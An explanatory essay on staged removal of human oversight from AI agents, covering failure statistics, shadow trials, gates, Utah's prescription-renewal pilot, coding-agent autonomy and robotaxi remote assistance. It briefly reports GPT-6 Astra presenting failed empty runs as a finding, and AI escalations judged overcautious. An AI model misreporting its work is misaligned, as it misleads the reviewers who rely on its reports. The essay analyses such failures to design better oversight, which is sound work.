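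The rule of three also assumes that cases are independent, and they may not be. If 250 customers return the same faulty kettle, the agent has solved something closer to one case than to 250. *Humanity's First Exam*, by the Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), provides evidence on how models' failures cluster. The exam has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models tried every question six times, without tools.

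The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered each of its four variants correctly four times. If those 16 tries had been independent, an accuracy of 97% would have given a score of only about 61% (0.97¹⁶). The actual score was higher partly because a model that fails a question often fails it every time, which also means that repeating the same test cases adds little evidence.

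Results on different but similar cases are closer to independent. Among the best 12 models, failing one question only slightly raised the chance of failing its variants, and most families of variants with a failure had just one troublesome question. So the retailer gets real evidence from a second, slightly different case, and an agent that handles a cracked kettle correctly can still get a cracked teapot wrong.

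Even mild clustering raises the bound, and a standard correction from survey statistics can be used to estimate by how much. It divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group of similar cases and r is the correlation within a group. Kelly and colleagues found correlations between 0.09 and 0.20 for the best 12 models. If the retailer's 250 refunds came in 25 groups of ten with correlations in that range, they would count as between 89 and 138 independent cases, and the bound would rise from 1.2% to between 2.2% and 3.4%. These correlations come from quiz questions, so a retailer would need to measure the correlation among its own cases.

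Harder cases often arrive later. An agent might start in a quiet month with simple returns, then face Christmas gifts, lost receipts and organised fraud. Suppose it fails in 0.1% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones. If 2% of cases are hard during the trial, it will fail in about 0.2% of all cases. If the share of hard cases then rises to 10%, the failure rate triples to 0.6%, although the agent hasn't changed. A trial of 250 cases would include only about five hard ones, and even if the agent handled all five correctly, that wouldn't rule out a 45% failure rate on hard cases.

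Photographs may make a task harder for an agent. The nine best models in *Humanity's First Exam* scored between 83% and 97% for consistency on text-only questions, but between 64% and 89% on questions with images. A retailer whose trial included only written claims should start a separate record when it lets the agent judge pictures of damaged goods.

When an agent moves to a new model version, the evidence for trusting it has to be gathered again. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% for consistency and Fable 5.2 scored 74%, so a record built up with one would have been a poor guide to the other. A version that is better on average can still make errors in cases that the old one handled well. A change of settings can matter as much. When Kelly and colleagues reduced how much Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned before answering, its score fell from 81% to 63%. A manager who lowers this setting to save money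 should treat the result as a new agent.

Each time the model is replaced, the retailer needs another 25 working days to show a failure rate below 0.1%, assuming its clerk catches 60% of errors. If the supplier replaces the model every two months, the retailer will spend more than half its time building up new records. It can shorten the work by running the new version on saved cases, provided that someone has established the right answers. These tests show whether the new version has lost an old ability, but not how it will handle requests unlike the saved cases.

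Finally, outsiders may behave differently once they know that nobody is checking. RAND's *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015) asks whether pedestrians will step in front of driverless cars because they trust the cars to stop. Customers may similarly invent more damage once they learn that no clerk reads their claims. A supervised record can't include this change because it happens only after supervision ends.

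### What the agent has to beat

Whether a failure rate is high depends on what it is compared with, and even people fall short of perfection. In *Humanity's First Exam*, people without tools answered 90.8% of the final set of original questions correctly, even though the researchers had already dropped the questions that people found hardest. This doesn't show that the best models are more reliable than people at ordinary work, because the researchers chose questions that had made at least one model fail and tested people on only one question from each family.

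Waiting for perfection also has drawbacks. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) argues that cars allowed on the road sooner might improve faster and save more lives overall. But a crash involving a car that wasn't ready could turn the public against the whole industry. The argument for early release is weak for the refund agent while a clerk is still reviewing its work, because the agent can learn from corrections without working unsupervised.

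The average professional is a more practical benchmark, though "average" can be defined in more than one way. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It judged the results by the standards it applies to employees. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or sent back the models' work on every task.

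In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the empty runs as a finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who read only the conclusion could have missed the error.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Again, no model met the employee standard on any task. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so the same work could pass or fail depending on which professional Epoch compared it with.

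The rule of three doesn't apply to an average like 82% because it isn't a success rate. A report can meet 82% of the criteria and still be useless because its main number is wrong. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, used a stricter method on 322 real jobs, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*. Experts wrote five to 20 criteria for each job, and a job counted as complete only if it met all the critical ones. The Remote Labor Index instead has people judge whether an agent's finished project is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier model than those in Epoch's tests, managed this on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index first came out.

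Passing such a test "most of the time" can be enough if somebody checks the result before it's used. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A designer can reject a bad chart in seconds. The same pass rate would be riskier for refunds, because the retailer may never learn about a bad one.

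The retailer already has an agent and a clerk working together, so it should compare the agent alone with that combination. Suppose a clerk working alone gets 3% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 2% wrong. If the clerk reviews the agent's refunds and stops 60% of its errors, 0.8% go out wrong. The agent makes fewer errors than the clerk, but removing the clerk would still result in two and a half times as many wrong refunds.

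That may still be worthwhile. At 200 refunds a day of $20 each, the difference is 2.4 refunds, or $48 a day. The same percentages would be much harder to accept for prescriptions. The comparison also changes as people improve. Kalra and Paddock called the human driver a moving target because the US death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. A clerk with a better display of the order history might stop 80% of the agent's errors instead of 60%, and the agent would then need a lower error rate to work alone.

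### Running the agent in parallel

A retailer can collect much of this evidence without risking money if the agent works in parallel with the clerk, which engineers often call shadow mode. The agent receives each request and records what it would do, but can't pay anyone or write to the customer. The clerk handles the same request without seeing the agent's answer. A second clerk then reviews the cases where the two differ, without knowing which answer came from the agent.

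This avoids automation bias in the first clerk's decision, since there is no suggestion to follow. It also measures the clerk's error rate on the same cases, which gives the retailer a human benchmark. Like a parallel trial, Epoch's test had a human benchmark for one task. A designer and Fable 5.1 each made a graphic from the same assignment, and the designer's was clean while the model's was cluttered.

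The second clerk also needs to check a sample of the cases where the agent and the first clerk agree, because both may be wrong. Suppose they disagree on 90 of 3,000 refunds, and the agent is wrong in 40 of those. The second clerk then checks 300 of the other 2,910 refunds and finds no errors. By the rule of three, up to 1% of the 2,910, or about 29, could still be wrong. If the second clerk is always right, the agent's error rate is therefore between about 1.3% and 2.3%, and checking only the disagreements would have given the lower figure.

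A parallel trial works best when each case consists of a single decision. In a conversation, the agent might ask for a photograph that the clerk doesn't request. The customer never sends one, so nobody can tell what the agent would have decided after seeing it. After that, the agent is responding to the clerk's conversation rather than the one it would have had with the customer.

The trial also can't reveal problems that begin only when the agent acts. A payment might go through twice because the connection dropped, a customer might misunderstand the agent's email, and fraudsters have no reason to probe the agent until it can pay them. To find these problems, the retailer has to let the agent handle some real refunds. Kalra and Paddock similarly suggested that pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability might be an essential step before self-driving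 cars are widely used.

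## Removing the checks in stages

Once the agent can pay real refunds, it is safer for the retailer to reduce the clerk's review in four stages than to stop it all at once. The stages are full review before release, full review afterwards, sampling, and escalation only. At the second stage, the retailer can no longer prevent an error, but it still finds as many as before. With sampling, most errors go unseen, though the retailer can still estimate how common they are. With escalation only, it can no longer make that estimate.

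The second stage shows what happens when the agent acts alone, while someone still counts every error. The retailer may want to skip it because the clerk still has to read everything, but going straight to sampling would invite fraud and make it harder to notice. If customers start inventing damage because no clerk checks their claims before they are paid, a clerk who reads everything will see it within days.

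The last stage depends on the agent recognising which cases it can't handle, which is a different skill from handling cases well. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 benchmark studies of agents that analyse maps and satellite images. In one study, the model that did best on solvable tasks rejected only 17% of the impossible ones, while another model rejected 90%. These are older models, but the retailer should still test escalation separately, for example by giving the agent claims that nobody could settle from the evidence provided. It should also keep reviewing a small sample of claims at this stage, because this can reveal errors that neither the agent nor a customer reports.

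### What a gate needs

A gate is a condition, set in advance, that the agent has to meet before the retailer removes a check. The first gate for refunds might require that:

- the agent has handled 1,000 refunds with its current model and settings
- clerks have stopped at least 60% of planted errors
- the upper bound on the agent's error rate, allowing for errors the clerks missed, is below 1%
- no refund has gone to the wrong person
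- a named manager has agreed to the move.

With a 60% catch rate, 1,000 refunds count as 600. If the clerks found one error, the upper bound would be 4.7 ÷ 600, or 0.8%, and the agent would pass. Two errors would raise the bound to 6.3 ÷ 600, or just over 1%, and the agent would fail. If the retailer chose the threshold after seeing the two errors, somebody would probably suggest 1.1% so that the agent would pass.

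Angelidis and colleagues propose a series of gates for agents that map disasters for emergency services:

| Stage | What the agent does | What it must show to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Repeats test tasks, some of them impossible | Consistent answers, and refusals when it can't answer |
| Replay | Works through past emergencies | Results close to the maps that analysts delivered at the time |
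| Shadow | Works on live emergencies, but nobody uses its maps | Lasting agreement with analysts across types of disaster |
| Supervised | Sends its maps through normal quality control | Few rejections over a set period |
| Conditional | Does low-consequence tasks alone | Continued good performance, or it loses the permission |

The replay stage would also suit a retailer, which could run the agent on last year's refunds without risking money. Angelidis and colleagues fix the order of the stages but let the emergency services set the pass marks. They found that no agent had formally passed even the first gate, because no benchmark they examined measured both consistency and refusals.

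*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives a more exact rule, applied to each of an agent's skills separately. It divides the agent's work into batches and calculates the share of outputs in each batch that a person had to correct. The agent can move up a tier if this share is below a set ceiling and lower than it was three batches earlier, and if a person records their approval. When an automatic quality score is available, enough of the outputs must also pass it.

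Read strictly, the rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate couldn't fall. Weber and Taneja themselves point out the more serious weakness that few corrections may mean only that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. They recommend planting errors to test whether the reviewer still catches them. Their small trial measured the quality of an agent's answers, so it provides no evidence that the promotion rule works.

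A named person should make the final decision because the numbers don't cover everything relevant. The agent might pass in November based on a quiet month's refunds, and a manager who knows Christmas is coming can delay the change. Preferably, the retailer should choose someone whose budget doesn't benefit from cutting the clerk's hours.

### What a sample can detect

Suppose the agent handles 1,000 refunds a month and gets 0.5% of them wrong, and the clerk reads a random 10%. The chance that all 100 refunds in the sample are right is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, so even a clerk who recognises every error has only a 39% chance of seeing one that month. On average, the clerk takes two months to find the first error, and by then the agent has got about ten refunds wrong.

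| Share read | Refunds read | Chance of finding an error, perfect reviewer | Chance if the reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 22% | 14% |
| 10% | 100 | 39% | 26% |
| 25% | 250 | 71% | 53% |
| 60% | 600 | 95% | 84% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 99% | 95% |

These chances depend almost entirely on the number of refunds the clerk reads, not the percentage. At a retailer with 10,000 refunds a month, a perfect reviewer reading a 10% sample would check 1,000 and almost certainly find an error. At a small shop with 200 refunds, the same reviewer would check 20 and have about a 10% chance of finding one. A sampling rule should therefore set a minimum number as well as a percentage.

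Noticing that the agent has become worse is harder than finding one error. The retailer could investigate whenever the clerk finds two or more errors in a month's sample of 100. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, this rule would cause about one false alarm a year. If the error rate rose to 2%, the rule would have only a 60% chance of detecting the change each month.

Sampling works best for common errors that do limited damage. To catch rare, serious errors, the clerk can read every case of a risky type and a smaller sample of the rest. If 50 of the 1,000 refunds are for more than $200, the clerk can read all 50 and another 50 from the remaining 950. That takes about as much work as a plain 10% sample, which would include only about five of the large refunds.

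### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's pilot with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors, is a rare case where the plan for removing a check is public. The plan is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Although the document is titled a draft, state officials and the company signed it in October 2025. The service opened in January 2026 under a temporary legal waiver.

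The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a dose. A renewal goes like this:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label.
2. Doctronic checks a national prescription database for a newer prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
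4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or passes the case to a doctor.
5. If the renewal goes ahead, the pharmacist receives it with a label showing that it came from an AI.

The AI must also escalate a case if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may be having a problem with the drug. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors. Escalation is therefore available from the first day, alongside any other review in force.

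The original list had about 190 drugs. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injectable drugs. But the drugs on it vary widely in risk, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants and blood thinners. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

Doctors' review of the remaining drugs decreases in three phases:

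| Phase | Cases covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every AI renewal decision, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every AI renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

The agreement sets no deadline for the reviews in phase 2. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says only that they take place soon after the AI issues the prescription. The delay matters because a doctor who spots a dangerous combination of drugs the same afternoon may reach the patient before they take the first pill, which won't be possible a month later.

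### Which 250, and which sample

Accounts of the pilot differ on whether the first number refers to patients or prescriptions. The signed agreement uses patients, as does the summary in *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. But *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program*, a January 2026 note from the law firm Hooper Lundy, gives the number as 250 prescriptions in each drug class.

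The state has since changed the rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot was originally going to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of drugs advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group. The office must still approve the move to phase 2.

The new rule is much stricter. The drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If the groups match those classes, Doctronic needs at least 2,250 prescriptions, 250 for each group, to move the whole list forward. Under a single count, rare drugs could have moved forward on the results for common ones. For example, if only ten of the 250 prescriptions had been for blood thinners, ten correct decisions would still have been compatible with an error rate as high as 26% for that group.

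The accounts also differ on phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the company will check a 10% sample in that phase. But the agreement requires doctors to review every decision, and the state's April letter also describes clinician review in phase 2, with random sampling only in phase 3. The office can amend the plan in writing, so Doctronic may know of a change that hasn't been published. If 0.5% of 1,000 renewals were wrong, doctors reviewing all of them would have about five errors to find, while a 10% sample would more likely than not contain none.

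In phase 3, a plain random sample of 5–10% would also include renewals of vitamins and blood thinners at the same rate. Doctronic could learn more from the same number of reviews by checking a larger share of the renewals that could do the most harm.

### The early results

The state published the first five months of data in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. When it recommended renewal, the first doctor to review the case agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with the AI in 97% of all recommended renewals.

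For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out like this:

| What the AI did | What the doctors concluded | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed with the AI | 22 |
| Escalated | The doctor found this appropriate | 193 |
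| Escalated | The doctor found this too cautious | 87 |

*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the results "very reasonable" and led with the 97% figure. That figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise its score but not lower it.

A fairer test would give both doctors every case. Suppose the second doctors would also have queried 9% overall. They supported the first doctor's query in 3% of recommended renewals, so they would have queried another 6% that the first doctor approved. The two doctors would then both have approved the same 85% of cases and queried the same 3%, agreeing in 88%. That is close to the first doctor's 91% agreement with the AI, and it fits a claim in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides that reviewers agree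 with the AI about as often as with each other.

The data have other weaknesses. Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget gave the number of cases. If doctors had reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the true rate of agreement with the first doctor could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

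A bigger problem is that the doctors judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor might have had no reason to suspect one. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to plant errors, so the data show how often doctors agreed with the AI but not how often they would have caught a mistake.

However, a request for more information isn't necessarily an error by the AI. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from the disagreements it analysed as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate.

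### Loosening the escalation rules

Doctors considered 31% of the escalations too cautious. The state welcomed that caution in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to change it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the AI to approve more.

That would save doctors' time. If the current percentages held in phase 3, then of every 1,000 requests, doctors would handle 280 escalated cases and review a sample of 36 to 72 renewals, so they would still see about a third of requests. Eliminating the 87 overcautious escalations would reduce this to about a quarter.

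But the record so far covers only renewals the AI recommended under its current rules. If Doctronic loosened the rules, the AI would start approving cases it now considers doubtful, and the 91% might not apply to them. The company should put those cases through full review first, even if other renewals have moved to a later stage. TechTarget quotes a related warning about "scope creep" from Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, who pointed out that suppliers may change a tool after it is adopted, with less scrutiny than it received at the start.

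### The medical board's objection

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment to adjust the dose and look for side effects or new drug interactions. Without one, it said, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

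The state refused the next day. It said that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good answer for phase 1, but the board's objection applies mostly after that, when the drug goes out before any doctor has looked at the case.

The two sides also seem to disagree about what the AI would replace. The board describes a careful reassessment at every refill. Doctronic claims in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the AI's questions might be more thorough than what patients get now. To settle this, somebody would need to measure how often doctors in Utah miss problems in ordinary refills, but the pilot's agreement doesn't require this.

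The American College of Physicians urged the board to oppose the next step, autonomous renewals, until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe and effective. Since the dispute, the state and the board have set up a joint working group.

In July 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report published by ABC News, said that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In August, seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. The 12-month agreement ended in October, and the pilot needed a new decision from the state to continue.

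### Gates with pass marks

Doctronic's agreement names what it will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not what score it needs. The state's office decides whether the results are good enough. Its newer pilots have pass marks:

| Pilot | To end review before release | To end full review afterwards | Lasting check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (refills) | 250 prescriptions per drug group, no pass mark, state approval | Another 1,000 patients, no pass mark | 5–10% a month |
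| Legion Health (psychiatric refills) | Over 98% agreement on 250 requests | Over 99% agreement on 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Pilots that also start treatment, such as Nolla Health's for acne | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stop" over hundreds of cases | Not stated as a number | At least 10% a month |

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the AI to block the request or pass it to a person. The pilots that start treatment have the lowest pass mark for agreement, although starting a drug is riskier than renewing one. They partly compensate by requiring two independent doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage.

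Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail all of these tests. Its 97% rate would pass the 95% test but fail both of Legion's. Each gate therefore needs a rule, set in advance, for how to count agreement, including when two doctors disagree. Without one, the company can choose the more favourable number afterwards.

Chance also affects whether an AI passes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's 98% mark for Legion allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail about one time in nine. Chance matters less at the second gate, which uses 1,000 requests.

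The state says it verifies companies' key figures and doesn't let them set their own benchmarks. But if a doctor approves everything without reading it, the AI will meet even a very high pass mark. It would also be useful to plant errors and check whether the doctor catches them.

Meanwhile, Utah expanded the programme in October 2026, approving three more health pilots that could eventually operate without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

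### When users remove the check themselves

Most people who stop supervising an agent do it by changing a setting, without an agreement, phases or a gate. Anthropic studied this among Claude Code users in February 2026, and The Greek Courier reposted the research as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action through in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more did so in over 40%.

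Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between a user's messages.) This suggests they were still watching. But switching off approval would itself cause part of the increase, because users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt the agent to stop a bad one, instead of refusing it.

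The study is limited evidence that experience creates trust. Anthropic points out that Claude Code required approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been adjusting it to suit their preferences. Also, people who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who remain even if nobody changed their habits.

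Anthropic also looked at individual tool calls, the actions taken by agents running on its models, including in other companies' products. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A model made these judgements from what was visible in each call, so it could have misclassified an unsupervised agent as supervised. The figures don't show whether a person was involved in the irreversible actions, where involvement matters most. Even at a rate of 0.8%, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones.

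CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another repost of the findings, reports that the agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

Part of the support for this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder. The estimate shows that users could give the model longer tasks, but they would still need to review the results because it would fail about half the time on tasks of that length.

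A developer who switches off approval of an agent's actions on a personal project mostly risks their own work. In a company, hundreds of employees may each do the same on shared systems, without any manager deciding to end the check or knowing when it ended. The company can at least record who changes the setting, for which projects and when. It can also allow the change only where an undo procedure has passed a test.

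### The end of human code review

Software teams have a second check after approving the agent's actions. A developer usually reads the finished code before anyone merges it into the shared version that the team builds on. Some teams now merge code that nobody has read.

Google DeepMind still relies heavily on people. In October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt, reported that AI wrote most of the lab's production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure is a poor measure of how many changes a person checked, because someone could have reviewed changes in the other 12% without helping to make them.

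Reviewers are under growing pressure. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Vendor data in Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* indicate that people were little involved in over 80% of agents' long-running turns, and that turns with little supervision produced the most code. If a developer's agents produce five times as much code, the developer has to review faster, spend most of the day reviewing or leave some of the code unread.

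Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes developers relying less on their own checks and more on evidence that the agent supplies, such as passed tests, screenshots and steps for reproducing a bug. This evidence is quick to check, but it isn't independent if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests. An agent that mistakes a 30-day refund deadline for a 60-day one will write code that allows 60 days and a test that confirms it.

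Reading the code isn't reliable either. People in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed most of the hidden defects but fixed about two in five. Whether those fixes are worth the reviewers' time depends on what the code does.

A team can use the same stages for code as the retailer uses for refunds. It could first let the agent merge changes to documentation and internal tools, with a developer reading all of them within a day. If the developer finds few problems, they could then read only a sample. Reviewing afterwards suits these changes because developers can usually restore the earlier version. It suits payment systems and access controls much less well, since restoring the old code won't recover money that has gone out or make leaked data private again.

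The gate should be based on the number of defects that the tests missed and reviewers caught, because the team will stop finding those defects when it stops reading changes. A team that goes straight from reading every change to reading none won't have this number, and its customers may be the first to find what the tests miss.

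## People on call once routine supervision ends

When an organisation stops supervising an agent's routine work, it usually keeps some people on call for the cases the agent can't handle. Doctors in Utah's pilot would still take the escalated prescriptions, and the refund clerk would still get claims with a missing order number. People on call see fewer cases than before, but the cases are harder and can arrive all at once, and whoever takes one hasn't followed what led to it.

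### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies that have removed their safety drivers still employ people who can help a car from a distance. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how this works. According to Waymo's letter in reply, a request goes like this:

1. The car meets something ambiguous and sends a question, while its software stays in control of the driving.
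2. The question goes to a free assistant who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The assistant looks at the scene and answers. The task may be as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean, or it may involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
4. The software accepts or rejects the advice, and the assistant becomes free for another car.

Waymo's assistants answer a car's request for help in seconds on average, but the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. The assistants don't watch particular cars and can't steer them. Waymo has built a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training. The most senior assistants also deal with collisions, police and towing.

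Tesla also lets its staff take direct control of a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. California now treats "remote assistant" and "remote driver" as separate jobs. Its definitions of them follow SAE International's, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. By November the fleet had grown to 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), which would have given the same 70 people 64 vehicles each. These are rough averages, since some cars are always parked, and Waymo treats its exact ratios as a trade secret.

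None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The report argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Waymo's other figures show that its assistants can't have been doing the driving, because its cars were covering more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an assistant was on duty. The assistants could still have been answering a question every five or ten miles.

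### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a human assistant that it's safe to cross, and waits at the junction for an answer.

In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m.

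Most crossings went well. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), a Reuters report. But the 829 cars operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That count includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion, so slow answers didn't cause all of the stops. Over 96% of the time, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to fetch the rest.

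*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how stopped Waymos affected emergency services. One delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a crew on its way to a fire, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. Emergency dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were on hold for most of the time they spent on those calls, including during one 53-minute call.

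The city received the most reports about stopped cars between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because the cars still had to return to a depot or find somewhere to park.

Waymo blamed a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. It had designed these checks during its early deployment and was now adjusting them to its current scale, according to the same Reuters report. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That seems mostly right, since each car did what Waymo had designed it to do. But making the cars wait in the junction was also a design choice. Hundreds of cars sending cautious requests can block a district, even if a single request causes little disruption.

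Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so that they send fewer questions. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and described extra training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It wouldn't say when it would have more capacity to respond. The California DMV's new rules require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds.

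A storm on 18 November 2026 provided a partial test. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, Waymo tracked the storm in advance, reduced its fleet and paused the service at about 11 a.m. Several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Reducing the fleet early probably helped, but there is usually no forecast for a power cut.

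### How many people to keep on call

A simple formula gives the average workload:

people busy = number of agents × requests per agent per hour × hours per request

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each sends a request for help once every two hours, and a person takes three minutes to answer. Then 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 25 people are busy on average. If requests rise tenfold, the average rises to 250.

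Even on a normal day, 25 people wouldn't be enough, because requests arrive unevenly and idle time in quiet minutes can't be saved for busy ones. The table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in how long they take to handle.

| People on call | Requests that have to wait | Average wait across all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 78% | 2.3 minutes |
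| 30 | 25% | 9 seconds |

Four extra people almost eliminate the wait, but they make little difference in a surge. Thirty people can answer 600 requests an hour. If requests rise to ten times the usual 500 an hour, the backlog grows by 4,400 an hour. Once requests return to normal, the team can clear only 100 old ones an hour, so it would need 44 hours to recover from one hour of surge.

That calculation applies to agents that move on to other cases while they wait. A robotaxi can't do this, so the queue can never be longer than the number of cars, but every car in it may be stopped in a street.

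### Why requests arrive together

The averages are an unreliable guide because one event can cause problems for all the agents at once. If a courier's tracking system fails, every refund claim that week may lack proof of delivery, and the refund agent will escalate them all. Switching to a more cautious version of the model could also increase escalations overnight.

Agents that run the same software also tend to request help in the same situations. When a traffic light is out, some human drivers hesitate and others cross, but Waymo's cars all follow the same rules about when to request help.

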